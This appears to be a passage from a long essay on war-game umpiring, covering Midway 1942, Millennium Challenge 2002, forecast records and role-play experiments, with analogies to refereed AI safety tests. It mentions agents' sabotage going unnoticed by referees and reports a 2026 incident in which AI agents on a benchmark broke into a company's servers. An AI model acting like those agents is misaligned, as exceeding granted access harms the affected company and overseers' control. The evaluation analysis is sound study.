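One of the group's four conditions for validity is that the sponsor, the organisation that commissions the game, accepts the game as valid. A deceptive game will easily meet that condition, so excluding it depends on the other conditions, which include honest and complete reporting. The group acknowledges that its definitions are "necessary but insufficient".

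### Remedies and the evidence for them

Among its remedies, the group recommends that the umpire's rulings follow written rules. Designers should record the experts' advice, their sources and every assumption at each stage and in the final report. An independent board should review the design, the play and the rulings. Sponsors and others with a major interest in the result may play the enemy, but they should not play their own side or act as umpires. The group also wants the sponsor to approve the written rules, which gives the sponsor some indirect influence over rulings it is not allowed to make.

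These recommendations come from experience, reading and structured discussion, not from experiments comparing games that followed them with games that didn't. The same is true of Verdy's requirement that umpires explain themselves, a custom of staff rides. The reasoning behind both is sound. If an umpire writes down that an attack failed because the defenders had been warned, a reader can check whether anyone warned them. In an AI test, a log of assumptions would also make state drift easier to find, because a later ruling that contradicted the log would stand out.

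Another common practice is to give umpires a table of agreed probabilities. Compton and colleagues describe meetings at which military and scientific experts settle the probabilities of common engagements before the game, so that umpires can look them up. This prevents an umpire from adjusting the odds to suit the story, although the experts may still agree on the wrong number. Epstein's reruns with AI referees give some support to limiting an umpire's discretion, since semi-rigid rulings were more consistent than free ones, though not necessarily more accurate.

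Evaluators can also use two techniques common in other kinds of measurement. They can rotate the umpires so that one agent doesn't always get the strict umpire and another the lenient one. This keeps the umpires' bias from looking like a difference between agents, though it doesn't make any umpire less biased. They can also rule on the same action by two methods, such as a table and free judgement. If the rulings differ, the result depends on the method and deserves a closer look.

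Several umpires could also estimate the chance of success without consulting each other, and the game could use the median. Suppose each of three umpires has a 10% chance of being badly wrong, independently of the others. The median can be badly wrong only if at least two of them are, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. But if all three learned the same mistaken doctrine, the median will contain the mistake too, so three copies of one language model are a poor substitute for three independent umpires.

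The umpires should make their estimates before they talk. Downes-Martin and colleagues followed a similar rule in their meeting, where members sorted ideas in silence before debating them. They cite psychological research to argue that this works better than ordinary brainstorming. That research is about how groups produce ideas, so it supports independent estimates by umpires only by analogy.

None of these precautions helps if someone senior can overturn a ruling, as happened in the Japanese navy's games before the battle of Midway. The working group advises recruiting senior leaders to run their part of the game as designed, and not letting them change its course during play to suit their own agendas.

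## Midway 1942 and Millennium Challenge 2002: overruled results and a constrained red team

From 1 to 4 May 1942, senior Japanese naval officers rehearsed the capture of Midway, an American island base in the Pacific, in a tabletop exercise aboard the battleship *Yamato*. The plan was Admiral Yamamoto's, and he hosted the exercise. His chief of staff, Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, ran it and served as chief umpire, so he was judging his superior's plan.

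### Nine hits or three

The officer playing the Americans sent bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled two dice and ruled that the bombers had scored nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. According to the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), Ugaki thought this ludicrous and cut the hits to three, which kept the *Akagi* afloat. The *Kaga* stayed sunk but reappeared in a later game about New Caledonia and Fiji. A month later, the U.S. Pacific Fleet reported sinking both ships and two other carriers in the real battle.

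Ugaki's ruling of three hits was closer to the real result than the umpire's nine. In the real battle, heavy bombers from the island carried out the kind of attack he had ruled on, dropping dozens of bombs on the Japanese carriers and missing with all of them. The museum's curator, Rob Doane, concludes that Ugaki's decision was sound. People usually tell the story as one of a warning ignored. In the Navy League version, the officer playing the Americans did exactly what their admiral later did, and the umpire ruled it "impossible". But it was dive bombers from American carriers that sank the Japanese carriers, and Cox (2017), in *The Victory—Barely*, calls the near-simultaneous arrival of three squadrons "a total fluke".

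The exercise may not have happened. No records of it survive, and the story comes from one witness, Fuchida Mitsuo, who commanded the *Akagi*'s air group and described it in Fuchida and Okumiya (1955), *Midway, the battle that doomed Japan*. Fuchida wrote that Japanese aircraft were on deck and minutes from taking off when the dive bombers struck, but according to official records they were in their hangars. He also falsely claimed to have attended Japan's surrender. Parshall (2010), in *Reflecting on Fuchida*, attacked his reliability, and Bennett (2013), in *Research & Debate*, replied that Parshall had set out to "bury Fuchida". Polmar, in *Direct from Genda*, sided with Bennett about Fuchida's conduct at Pearl Harbor, but that doesn't settle what happened aboard the *Yamato*. Although Parshall doubts Fuchida's reliability, he and his co-author Anthony Tully dismiss the exercise in their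 history of the battle as "four days of scripted silliness", a verdict that presumably also depends a good deal on Fuchida's account.

Fuchida's broader accusation matters more than the nine hits. He wrote that Ugaki often set aside the umpires' rulings, and that every operation from Midway to Hawaii then went smoothly in the game. Selective overruling can bias a game even if each correction is right. Suppose umpires make 100 rulings and get 20 wrong, ten in each side's favour. A chief umpire who corrects only the ten that hurt his own side raises accuracy from 80% to 90%, but all the remaining errors favour his side. Rereading only the records that an AI grader has flagged creates the same imbalance, because it can correct false flags but not missed ones.

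Reviving the *Kaga* is easier to defend, because the officers had another operation to rehearse and would have learned little about it without their carriers. But the later game could show only how that operation might go if the *Kaga* survived Midway, and anyone using its results needed to know that.

### The opening attack in Millennium Challenge

The evidence is much better for Millennium Challenge 2002, an American exercise in which the organisers also restored sunken ships. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes it as the largest joint experiment the country had conducted. Congress ordered the exercise, which cost $250 million. More than 13,500 people took part, some moving real troops and aircraft at nine sites and others fighting in computer simulations at 17. The main purpose was to assess "rapid decisive operations", the idea that superior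 information would let American forces win quickly.

*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) draws on interviews with most of the senior officials involved. The scenario was set in 2007. A blue team of 350 people represented the United States, and a red team of 90 played a hostile power resembling Iraq or Iran. A control group acted as umpire. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, chose Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, to lead the red team and announced beforehand that it could win.

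Van Riper had reason to doubt this. In an exercise the year before, the control group had told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were. The umpires had assumed that future sensors would find them.

This time, Blue opened with an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper expected an attack and struck first. His forces fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. He had sent sensitive orders by courier and kept his aircraft off the radio, so Blue had little to intercept. Within about ten minutes, 19 ships had sunk, including the aircraft carrier.

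### How nineteen losses became four

The control group ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or amphibious ship. Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, says the group worked backwards from the fewest ships Blue needed to continue. Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, gives a different reason, that an adjudicator decided the attack "wouldn't have happened" in real warfare.

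Neither of these reasons justifies the figure of four. If Blue needed its ships for the next part of the exercise, the umpires could have let the 19 losses stand as a result and then started again with a new fleet. If the attack was unrealistic, they needed to work out what a realistic one would have done, which they did not do.

The organisers had grounds to doubt the 19 sinkings. In *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), a Department of Defense briefing, Kernan explained that real ships were taking part and had to stay in training lanes near the coast. The simulation copied their positions, which put the fleet within sight of the enemy instead of over the horizon. The ships' simulated defences had also begun firing at commercial traffic, so the staff had switched those defences off.

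A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare had estimated the losses for Van Riper's side of the argument. When he learned that the simulation wrongly prevented some of Blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched weapons, he removed every hit by such weapons. This reduced the losses by only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, so the result didn't depend on that fault. But the recount still assumed that the fleet was close to shore with its other defences switched off, so nineteen is a poor estimate of how many ships a real fleet would have lost.

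Another finding from the attack holds up better because it doesn't depend on the range of the ships' missiles. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment, said that Blue's new intelligence method had "obviously" failed, because the staff didn't see the attack coming although their commander suspected it. Van Riper points out that an assessment nine days before the exercise had noted Red practising simultaneous strikes on an important naval target. Red then rehearsed the attack with about two-thirds of the planned aircraft, and Blue did nothing.

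### The limits on Red after the restart

Kernan justified restoring the ships by saying that real troops were waiting in North Carolina and California to practise landings, and that he had the transport aircraft for only 36 hours. This is a good reason to give Blue a new fleet, but it doesn't explain why the organisers also had to control what Red did for the rest of the exercise. Van Riper lists their instructions and the reasons he was given.

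| Date in 2002 | Instruction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July | At night, Blue may start ground combat but Red may not | Too few staff to run full operations round the clock |
| 29 July | Red must turn on air-defence radars so that Blue can destroy them | Blue had not cleared the way for the live landings |
| 29 July | Red may not use chemical weapons | Out of character for the commander Van Riper was playing |
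| 1 August | Red still may not use them | Blue's response involved secrets above the exercise's classification |
| 5 August | Red must surrender two of four disputed islands | Blue lacked the numbers to attack all four |
| 5–9 August | The control group reveals where Red's commander is, until Blue kills him | Blue could not find him |

Red also had orders not to shoot at the transport aircraft in the landings. From 29 July, the exercise director sent instructions straight to Van Riper's chief of staff. Van Riper gave up command six days into the exercise and stayed on as an adviser.

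Kernan told reporters in September that the organisers "did not preconceive anything". But Joint Forces Command conceded in its final report, which Zenko quotes, that it had constrained Red until "the end state was scripted" and so ensured a Blue victory. The two sides therefore agree that Red was constrained, but disagree about whether this spoiled the experiment.

In the organisers' defence, Kernan put forward only two of the four main concepts after the scripted exercise and judged that the other two, including the intelligence method, weren't ready. Some of what the organisers wanted to learn also didn't depend on who won, such as whether a commander could plan an operation from an aircraft in flight. Kernan says that in one raid he cared less about whether it succeeded than about how quickly commanders could plan it. A scripted enemy may be good enough for questions like these.

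But a script can give false support to what is being tested. Blue's commander cited a planned raid on a terrorist group as a success for the intelligence method. Van Riper found that the control group's staff had supplied the information, and that the organisers later reworked the operation so that it appeared to come from the method's database.

### What an opponent finds that an umpire misses

Cash complained that Van Riper confused the roles of opposing force and red team. An opposing force gives troops someone to train against, and its commander accepts limits so that they practise the right things. A red team attacks the concept itself, from the day someone first writes it down. The distinction is useful, but it also counts against the organisers. If Van Riper led only an opposing force, then Blue's victory over it was a training result and weak evidence that the concepts would work.

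A red team is useful because it has a motive to look for what the makers of an umpire's model did not think of. The control group used a computer model to predict how Blue's attacks would affect Red's communications. Its staff assumed that once Blue had destroyed Red's main network, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. Van Riper's officers used couriers and had worked together long enough to act on brief orders. He had to give the control group detailed briefings before it stopped assuming that Red would communicate as Blue did.

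Red also had a reason to check the numbers that favoured Blue. Van Riper counted 117 interceptors that Blue had fired at his ballistic missiles. The first 50 interceptors capable of stopping such missiles were not due until 2008, so even if all 50 had arrived a year early, Blue fired 67 more than it could have had. A program that kept count of Blue's interceptors would have prevented this, provided someone had entered the right starting stock.

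Haffa and Patton (2001), in *Wargames*, had described a similar case the year before. An Air Force game tested whether a small force at primitive bases could halt an armoured advance. Research had suggested that the force's anti-tank weapons might achieve only a fraction of their advertised success rate against a clever enemy in difficult terrain. The umpires used the higher rate anyway and found the idea workable without checking whether enough weapons would arrive if the rate were lower. Haffa and Patton, who had played on both sides in such games, recommended testing a force until it fails.

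An opponent who wants to win will also exploit faults in the exercise. Kernan said that Van Riper "knew exactly when we were going to have to do certain things", because the real aircraft flew to a timetable. A strike timed to meet those aircraft shows a weakness in the exercise's schedule, but may not show one in the plan. Van Riper was also a known sceptic of the new concepts, and Zenko thinks both he and the organisers had made up their minds beforehand.

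The blue team can help validate the result because it has a motive to find faults that favour Red, as the Navy did when it objected to the position of its ships. Red looks for faults that favour Blue, so using objections from both teams avoids the one-sided correction that Fuchida described at Midway. Somebody independent still has to decide which objections are right, ideally by rerunning the disputed part.

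### What a red team needs

Van Riper's experience suggests several conditions for this to work, and freedom of action is the most obvious. It can't be unlimited, since no organiser would let simulated nerve gas cancel a real parachute drop that can't be rescheduled. But the organisers could have set the limits in advance and recorded each refused move with an estimate of its effect. They could also have held the live landings separately.

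A red team also needs to know the rules, though not its opponent's positions. The organisers had rightly cut Van Riper's computers off from Blue's data, but Kernan said that Van Riper also didn't know some of the practical constraints behind the control group's decisions. Players who know the rules will look for loopholes, and it is better that they find them during the exercise than that an enemy finds them later.

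When Red thinks a ruling is wrong, it should be able to appeal to someone outside the control group. The retired naval officer's estimate is an example of what an appeal might contain. He listed the ships and the hits on each, and recounted when he learned of a fault. The control group kept its own figure, and nobody had the authority to choose between his figure and theirs.

Finally, the red team needs to publish its own report, unedited by the organisers. Van Riper gave six copies of his to senior leaders and heard nothing back. The report was classified secret, and Jones requested its release in 2013. The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low Tech Warfare* (2024) recounts that five agencies reviewed the request and the Pentagon released part of the report after eleven years. Until then, readers had only the official report, in which Joint Forces Command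 called the loss of the carrier group "moderately unsuccessful".

In AI safety, red teaming usually means trying to make a model misbehave. A refereed test could also use a red team against the referee. One group would look for misconduct that the referee misses, and another for honest actions that it makes look like misconduct. They would have an advantage over Van Riper, because no real aircraft would be waiting for the exercise to continue. Kernan said he would prefer to test concepts in simulation, where the staff can stop, go back and try again. When a ruling is disputed, evaluators can go back to it, continue the run under each ruling, and report both results.

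### Pressure from superiors, players and sponsors

Even a fair procedure can fail if the person running the game cannot protect it. In *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, Downes-Martin (2014) describes how the game director's superiors, the senior players, and the sponsor who commissioned the game can distort it. If umpires are as dominant as he argues elsewhere, the people who can overrule them have even more influence over the game.

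Superiors may have run games themselves long ago and overestimate how much they remember. Downes-Martin watched one superior and the sponsor's representative force changes on a major game during play, over the director's objections. The game lost information the sponsor needed, and nobody could connect the results from before and after the changes. In another game, a retired three-star officer leading a team redesigned the rules during play, damaging the results a four-star officer had commissioned. Senior players know their subject, but few know how to design a game, and some want to promote an answer they already have.

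Sponsors may also want a particular answer, or leave the work to staff who misunderstand what the sponsor wants. Downes-Martin once refused to continue work on a game until he had met the sponsor in person. The sponsor then contradicted his own staff about the game's most important objective.

These recollections come from one practitioner and favour people in his own job, but they describe the organisation of both exercises well. In the Midway exercise, Ugaki was both the chief umpire and a member of the planning admiral's staff. In Millennium Challenge, Cash told reporters that his directorate had developed the concepts and also designed the experiment that tested them. He insisted that he worked hard to make concepts fail, and he may have meant it, but outsiders could not check. Van Riper also fits the account, as a senior player who set out to prove the concepts wrong.

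Downes-Martin advises directors to ask the sponsor at the start what they want, why they want it, why they don't already have it, and when they are due to leave their post. The answers make it harder for anyone to change the game's purpose later. He would also keep the game's funding out of the sponsor's control. If a superior still orders a change during play, the director should explain the likely damage, obey a direct order, and record in the final report who made the change and what it affected.

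A company that commissions a safety test of its own model is in the sponsor's position, and its managers may also be the evaluators' superiors. They can influence the result without overturning any ruling. After a bad first run, they can ask for the referee's instructions to be rewritten, perhaps for good reasons, and publish only the second run. A dated record of each change, with the scores before and after, would let readers judge whether the agent had improved or the test had become easier.

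## War-game forecasts against what happened

A war game can mislead even when nobody overrules its umpires. One way to check a game's accuracy is to compare it with a later war, and several well-known games were followed by similar conflicts.

| Game | Who ran it and ruled | What it indicated | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval War College games of a war with Japan, 1919–1941 | College staff, under written rules | A fleet crossing the Pacific would need island bases on the way | The US Navy advanced through the islands in 1943–45 |
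| Sigma games on Vietnam, 1964 | A control team working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Limited bombing of North Vietnam would fail | Sustained bombing began in 1965 and failed |
| *The Atlantic*'s game on Iran, 2004 | Sam Gardiner, a retired air force colonel | The United States had no military solution | The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 |
| US Central Command's game on Iran, 2012 | Central Command | An Israeli strike would draw in the United States | Israel struck in June 2025 and the United States joined in |
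| Marine Corps University game on Ukraine, early 2022 | The university's war gamers | Russia would advance on several fronts and meet hard fighting around the cities | The first week of the invasion looked similar |
| Games for Ukraine's counteroffensive, early 2023 | American, British and Ukrainian officers | At best, Ukraine would reach the Sea of Azov in 60 to 90 days | The attack stopped far short of the sea |

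### The Pacific war and Nimitz's remark

Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, studied at the Naval War College in 1922–23. In a 1960 address there, he said that so many people had played out the war with Japan, in so many ways, that nothing in it came as a surprise. The magazine *Sea History* (2020) quotes him as making one exception, for the kamikaze attacks, in which Japanese pilots deliberately crashed into ships. It adds that he was "playing to his audience". In the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Nimitz Diary Unveils Naval War College Legacy of Learning*, the historian Craig Symonds makes the weaker claim that the games had anticipated everything except the kamikaze attacks "at some level".

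The weaker claim could be true even if no single game was a good forecast. Suppose each of 100 varied games has a 5% chance of including a given event, such as a night battle off a particular island. The chance that at least one game includes it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. An officer who looks back over all 100 games will find almost everything that happened in the war, along with many events that never happened.

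Other evidence suggests that the war did contain surprises. Jon Scott Logel, a professor in the college's war gaming department, writes in an essay for the Hoover Institution that the games produced leaders who could win a war "fundamentally different from what they had anticipated". Pyke (2016), a master's thesis on American intelligence between the wars, found that assessments of Japan's strategic and industrial weakness were accurate but those of its tactics and technology were flawed. Pyke studied intelligence reports, not games, but game designers need figures for the enemy and may take them from such reports.

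The best-supported forecast from these games concerns bases. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) describes how games in the 1920s and 1930s repeatedly indicated that the navy would need the Mariana, Caroline and Marshall islands to supply any campaign to relieve the Philippines. Many officers preferred to sail straight from Pearl Harbor to the Philippines, and their view prevailed until the mid-1930s. Norman Friedman writes in another essay for the Hoover Institution that comments on the outcome of the college's main game of 1933 led the head of the navy to revise the war plan. The navy carried out the revised plan in 1943–45. The game therefore helped bring about the campaign it appears to have predicted, and the direct advance that it indicated would be a mistake never took place.

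A third essay for the Hoover Institution calls Nimitz's quotation part of a myth and attributes the games' influence mainly to the officers they trained. Nimitz said something similar in a speech at the college on 2 December 1941, five days before the attack on Pearl Harbor. He praised its graduates for their reasoning and did not claim that its games had predicted anything.

### Vietnam

In *Role Playing*, Armstrong (2001) retells the journalist David Halberstam's account of senior American officers who simulated the bombing of North Vietnam in war games, almost certainly the Sigma games. They found that limited bombing would not achieve its aims, and that unlimited bombing had some military advantages but was worse overall than not bombing at all. President Johnson and his advisers chose limited bombing, which failed.

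This forecast is unusually clear because it concerned a specific policy that the government then tried. We can check only part of it, since nobody knows how the war would have gone without bombing. The rulings also depended on a judgment about how North Vietnam's leaders would respond to bombing, which no table could supply. A control team that expected them to give in could have produced the opposite result from the same moves.

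It is also unclear how much the game added, because George Ball, the under secretary of state, reached a similarly gloomy conclusion without one in a memorandum that October.

### Ukraine and Iran

James Lacey, Tim Barrick and Nathan Barrick described the Marine Corps University game in the online magazine *War on the Rocks* on 2 March 2022, six days after Russia invaded. The game closely resembled the news, but it was already public knowledge where Russian troops had gathered, so a forecaster with a map might have expected the same lines of advance. The game covered only the opening phase of the war and could not show that Russia would give up its attack on Kyiv within weeks.

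*The Washington Post* reported in December 2023 that officers from the United States, Britain and Ukraine had held eight major tabletop games to plan the counteroffensive. The games' forecast of 60 to 90 days was the best case. American officers wanted the attack to begin in mid-April and concentrate on one line of advance, but Ukraine began in June and attacked along three. Defenders of the games can therefore argue that Ukraine never carried out the plan the games tested, while critics can reply that a useful game would have revealed how easily the plan's conditions might fail. The newspaper also reported that American intelligence officials gave the offensive only about an even chance of success.

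The Iran games are even harder to score. Gardiner concluded that there was no military solution, but it is unclear what would count as one. It might mean destroying nuclear sites, delaying a bomb by several years or ending the programme permanently, and a war could destroy the sites without permanently ending the programme.

Central Command's game, which *The New York Times* reported in 2012, was more specific. In it, Iran responded to an Israeli strike by hitting an American warship and killing about 200 people, and the United States retaliated. When Israel did attack Iran in June 2025, the United States joined in before Iran had attacked any American forces. Iran then fired missiles at an American base in Qatar and killed nobody. The game correctly forecast that an Israeli strike would lead to American involvement, but not how. The game is less relevant to the 2026 war, because Israel and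 the United States fought together from the start.

### Green's experiments

Real conflicts have no comparison group. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, came closer to one by using real conflicts with known outcomes, most of them disguised. He asked different groups to choose the actual decision from a short list. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) used six conflicts. Role-players were right 64% of the time, game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, 37%, and people using unaided judgement 28%. Picking at random would have given 27%.

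The role-players were mostly university students. In the sessions that Green ran, each read a description of the dispute and of one role, put on a name badge and met the other characters. They could negotiate formally or talk in private, and usually finished within an hour or so. The group's decision was its forecast. If a group ran out of time, it recorded the decision it thought it would have reached.

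In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) dropped one of the six conflicts, in which a drug company's board decided whether to keep selling a harmful product. The consumers on the other side took no part, so there was no interaction to simulate. This was also the only conflict in which game theorists had forecast more accurately than role-players, with 84% correct against 76%. Green added three new conflicts, and the table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the resulting eight.

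| Conflict | Chance | Students' unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' demand for state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in new steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
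| Iraq and Syria's dispute over river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The averages rest on 354 forecasts from unaided judgement, 101 from 23 game theorists and 105 from role-playing groups. Role-players closed 47% of the gap between chance and perfect accuracy ((62 − 28) ÷ (100 − 28)), compared with about 4% for the others. They beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by luck about once in 256 times. The role-players' most common decision was correct in seven of the eight conflicts. The exception was the artists' dispute, in which the government gave way completely but most groups expected a compromise.

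Few people expected this. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who had begun this line of research, asked 77 people interested in conflicts how accurate each method would be. The median guesses were 50% for game theorists, 40% for role-players and 30% for unaided judgement.

### Objections to the experiments

Ido Erev and colleagues, and separately Paul Goodwin, suggested that the first set of conflicts might not suit game theory. Green chose the three new ones to resemble conflicts that game theorists had analysed themselves. The theorists scored 39% on the new conflicts, up from 26% on the five earlier ones, but role-players still scored 63%. These results don't test formal game theory, because there is no sign that the theorists built mathematical models. In the first study, they reported spending nearly 40 minutes on each conflict, and those who spent longer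 did no better.

The blog post *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016) reports another objection, by Gary Bolton, that designing a role-play already requires knowledge of game theory. That may be so, but the theorists and the students who used their own judgement read the same descriptions as the role-players and still made worse forecasts.

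Hindsight is a greater worry. Except in the football and nurses' disputes, the researchers listed the possible decisions after the real conflict had ended. Someone who knows the outcome may include the details that led to it and leave out those that suggested a different one. Readers scored close to chance, so the descriptions probably didn't give the answer away obviously, but they might contain subtler clues that emerge only when people act out the roles. The football and nurses' disputes offer some reassurance, since role-players scored 60% on the first and 82% on the second.

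Independent replication is also missing. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argued that the biases in Green's first study favoured game theory, so role-playing's real advantage was probably larger. But Armstrong had supplied much of the role-playing data. Green and Armstrong later co-wrote *Role Thinking* (2011), in which people tried to think through each side's position without acting it out. Across nine conflicts, 27 naval postgraduates were right 31% of the time and 103 students 33%, with chance at 28%. Groups that interacted in role-plays of the same conflicts were right 60% of the time. If the result holds up, the benefit comes from the interaction, since neither expertise nor careful thought about the other side produced it.

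Green's role-plays had no umpire. The outcome was whether the players agreed or refused, so nobody had to decide whether an attack succeeded or how a population reacted. The experiments therefore support having separate people play each side, but provide no evidence that a referee's rulings are accurate. They also covered one decision at a time, chosen from a handful of options, while a forecast from a war game lasting many moves depends on getting a series of decisions and consequences right. Only one of the eight conflicts was between countries.

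### Why the record has no hit rate

Nobody knows how often war games forecast correctly, because nobody knows how many forecasts they have made. Hanley lists nine games or sets of games that came before real operations, from the Russo-Japanese War to the Tet offensive in Vietnam, and says that almost all accurately predicted what would drive success. The list includes the disputed Midway exercise. Hanley offers the games as examples of the method's value, so the list can't show how often games in general are right.

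Hanley recounts that in February 1990 a US Navy study group played an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait. The group correctly anticipated an unusual coalition, difficulty in transporting forces and a shortage of precision weapons, though in the game Iraq also advanced towards the Saudi oil fields. Many senior officials who heard about the game in March showed no interest because they thought of Iran as the enemy. Requests for the documents increased when Iraq invaded in August, and without the invasion the game would probably have been forgotten.

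This kind of selection can make a poor method look good. Suppose 200 games each produce one forecast, and 20 of the forecasts turn out right. If people remember 80% of the hits and 5% of the misses, they will remember 16 hits and 9 misses. The remembered games will have a hit rate of 64%, although the true rate is 10%.

Dramatic failures, such as the sunken fleet in Millennium Challenge, also attract attention, so the bias doesn't always favour games. Most forgotten games are ones in which little happened or which simulated a war that never came. Others remain secret, and in a panel at the Hoover Institution, researchers who collect old games described getting them released as a very long and difficult process, even for games that have reached their declassification date.

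Even with a complete archive, people would still disagree about how to score forecasts. Hanley counts a game as accurate if it identified the factors that mattered, but supply and intelligence matter in nearly every war. Many forecasts are also conditional, as in the Ukrainian counteroffensive. And a warning that leaders act on may prevent the event it describes, so a successful warning can look like a false alarm. In 1933, for example, the navy changed its plan. By contrast, Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, ignored a role-play in which its own executives played rival generators, because the result clashed with what they believed about the market. A manager later told Green that the role-play had "already foretold the future".

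Numerical forecasts are easy to check. Hanley reports that computer models predicted 30,000 American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War, but there were about 300, half of them outside battle. Game directors could make their own forecasts just as easy to check if, before the event, they wrote down the conditions, a probability and the outcomes that would count as misses, then deposited the forecast with someone outside the organisation. They would need to do this for every game, including those about wars that never happen.

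### Rubel's account of what a game can teach

Robert Rubel, a former chairman of the Naval War College's wargaming department, thinks that people who score war games as predictions misunderstand them. In a 2006 article, he argues that games produce "indicative" knowledge. A game can show what might happen and which causes might lead to which effects, but someone still has to judge whether these apply in reality. He contrasts this with bridge design, where engineers can be very confident in their calculations because they know the formulas and materials. In war, people often don't know which factors matter, and chance can defeat even a good decision.

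Some lessons take much less judgement to confirm. In one homeland security game, a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally rather than expect it to arrive, which anyone could confirm by reading the rules. Another game showed that none of the armed services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault.

For less certain lessons, Rubel suggests treating the record of a game as artificial military history. An analyst finds out what happened, traces each event back to the players' decisions and the umpires' rulings, and asks whether the reasons would hold outside the game. The result of a rigidly adjudicated game can be informative if the rules represent reality well. In a freely adjudicated game, the umpires may decide what situation the sponsor needs next and work backwards to the battles that would produce it.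 Such a game can still expose a defect in a plan, but Rubel says nobody should use it to predict who would win.

The analyst must also look for artifacts, which are events caused by the game rather than by anything it represents. An umpire may consult the wrong table. Players tend to be more aggressive than real commanders, partly because no lives are at stake and partly because the game ends after the last move, so they have no reason to hold forces back for the next day. Dice can also create artifacts. In one teaching game, a small fleet that could score a hit only by rolling a one or two on a ten-sided die did so five times in a row. The chance of that was 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000, yet those hits decided the battle. Most war games are run only once, so there are no other runs to show that such a result is rare.

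Rubel warns against counting how often something happens across different games. He imagines two games in which several ships of one type sink. The first game tests the ships' defences. In the second, the umpires sink them to give the staff something to report. Adding the losses together would make the ships look vulnerable even though the second game didn't test their defences. He recommends combining the lessons from different games instead. For example, one game might reveal a fault in communications and another a shortage of weapons.

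His last concern is the unwelcome lesson that people ignore, which he calls a "whisper". The need for island bases was one. Another comes from the disputed Japanese rehearsal for Midway, where someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet. The planners seem to have ignored the question because their plan depended on surprise, and they didn't add more search aircraft.

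### What could count against an insight

War gamers often say that games provide insight, not prediction. Rubel writes in *The Medium Is the Message* (2019) that games "reveal rather than prove" and do not give the same result each time people replay them. Logel also rejects prediction and calls repeated gaming a way to find paths to failure and success. It is sensible not to treat one game as a forecast of one war, but disclaiming prediction can also protect a bad game from criticism, because people can praise its foresight if its events come true and say it was never meant to predict if they don't.

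The distinction is weaker than it sounds, because an insight that helps someone decide must imply something about what will happen. Rubel accepts this in his earlier article, where he says that valid knowledge is predictive to the extent that it helps people choose better. For example, "the fleet needs island bases" implies that a fleet without them is likely to fail. A fuel calculation showing that ships could make the journey and fight without resupply could count against that prediction.

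In the 2000 Global War Game, American players had to act very quickly at the start of a war to avoid terrible losses. They did, and won decisively, and the official report enthusiastically credited computer networks that sped up command. Rubel, who had watched the game, thought this conclusion was invalid. A small group of experts had played the national leadership and, under pressure from the game's directors, approved everything unrealistically fast. Replaying the game with a slower, more cautious leadership would test the conclusion. If the advantage disappeared, the original result would have depended more on that group's behaviour than on the networks.

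A claim that something could happen is much harder to refute than a prediction that it will, because refuting it requires proof that the thing is impossible. Such claims are therefore easy to make. A game that produces one is useful if the possibility was new to the planners, which they can check by listing the possibilities they have in mind before play begins. Whether the possibility deserves money and attention depends on how likely it is, so the planners still need a prediction.

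Claims about training need a different test, such as whether officers who had never played did equally well in the war. If they did, that would weaken Logel's view that the interwar games taught officers good habits of thought. Friedman offers a rough comparison with Britain, whose naval college in the 1930s gave students a single lecture on naval aircraft and one game. He judges the Royal Navy's record in the air generally undistinguished. This is weak support for Logel's view, because the two navies also had different ships, aircraft and enemies.

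An apparent insight from a war game may also be something the umpire already believed. If an umpire assumes that convoys without air cover always suffer heavy losses, and rules accordingly, the losses in the game are no evidence that the assumption is true. Similarly, if the referee in a safety test assumes that colleagues never notice an agent's sabotage, the result is no evidence that real colleagues would miss it.

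## One exercise ruled again by different referees

If an umpire's beliefs can be mistaken for an insight from the game, it helps to know how much a different umpire would change the result. War gamers can't find this out by replaying the game, because players who receive a different ruling then make different moves. In an experiment published in October 2026, Epstein kept the moves and die rolls of one exercise and changed only the referee, which he calls a judge. This method can measure how far umpires are the dominant players Downes-Martin claims they are, at least for single rulings.

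### The exercise and its rulebook

The exercise concerns a real incident of July 2026, in which AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Seven roles, including the lab, outside investigators, a regulator and the next generation of agents, act over six simulated months. A fixed script supplies all their actions, so no role reacts to a ruling. Epstein used nine games, one for each combination of three standards of evidence about the agents' intentions and three sets of die rolls. Each game has 42 actions, for a total of 378.

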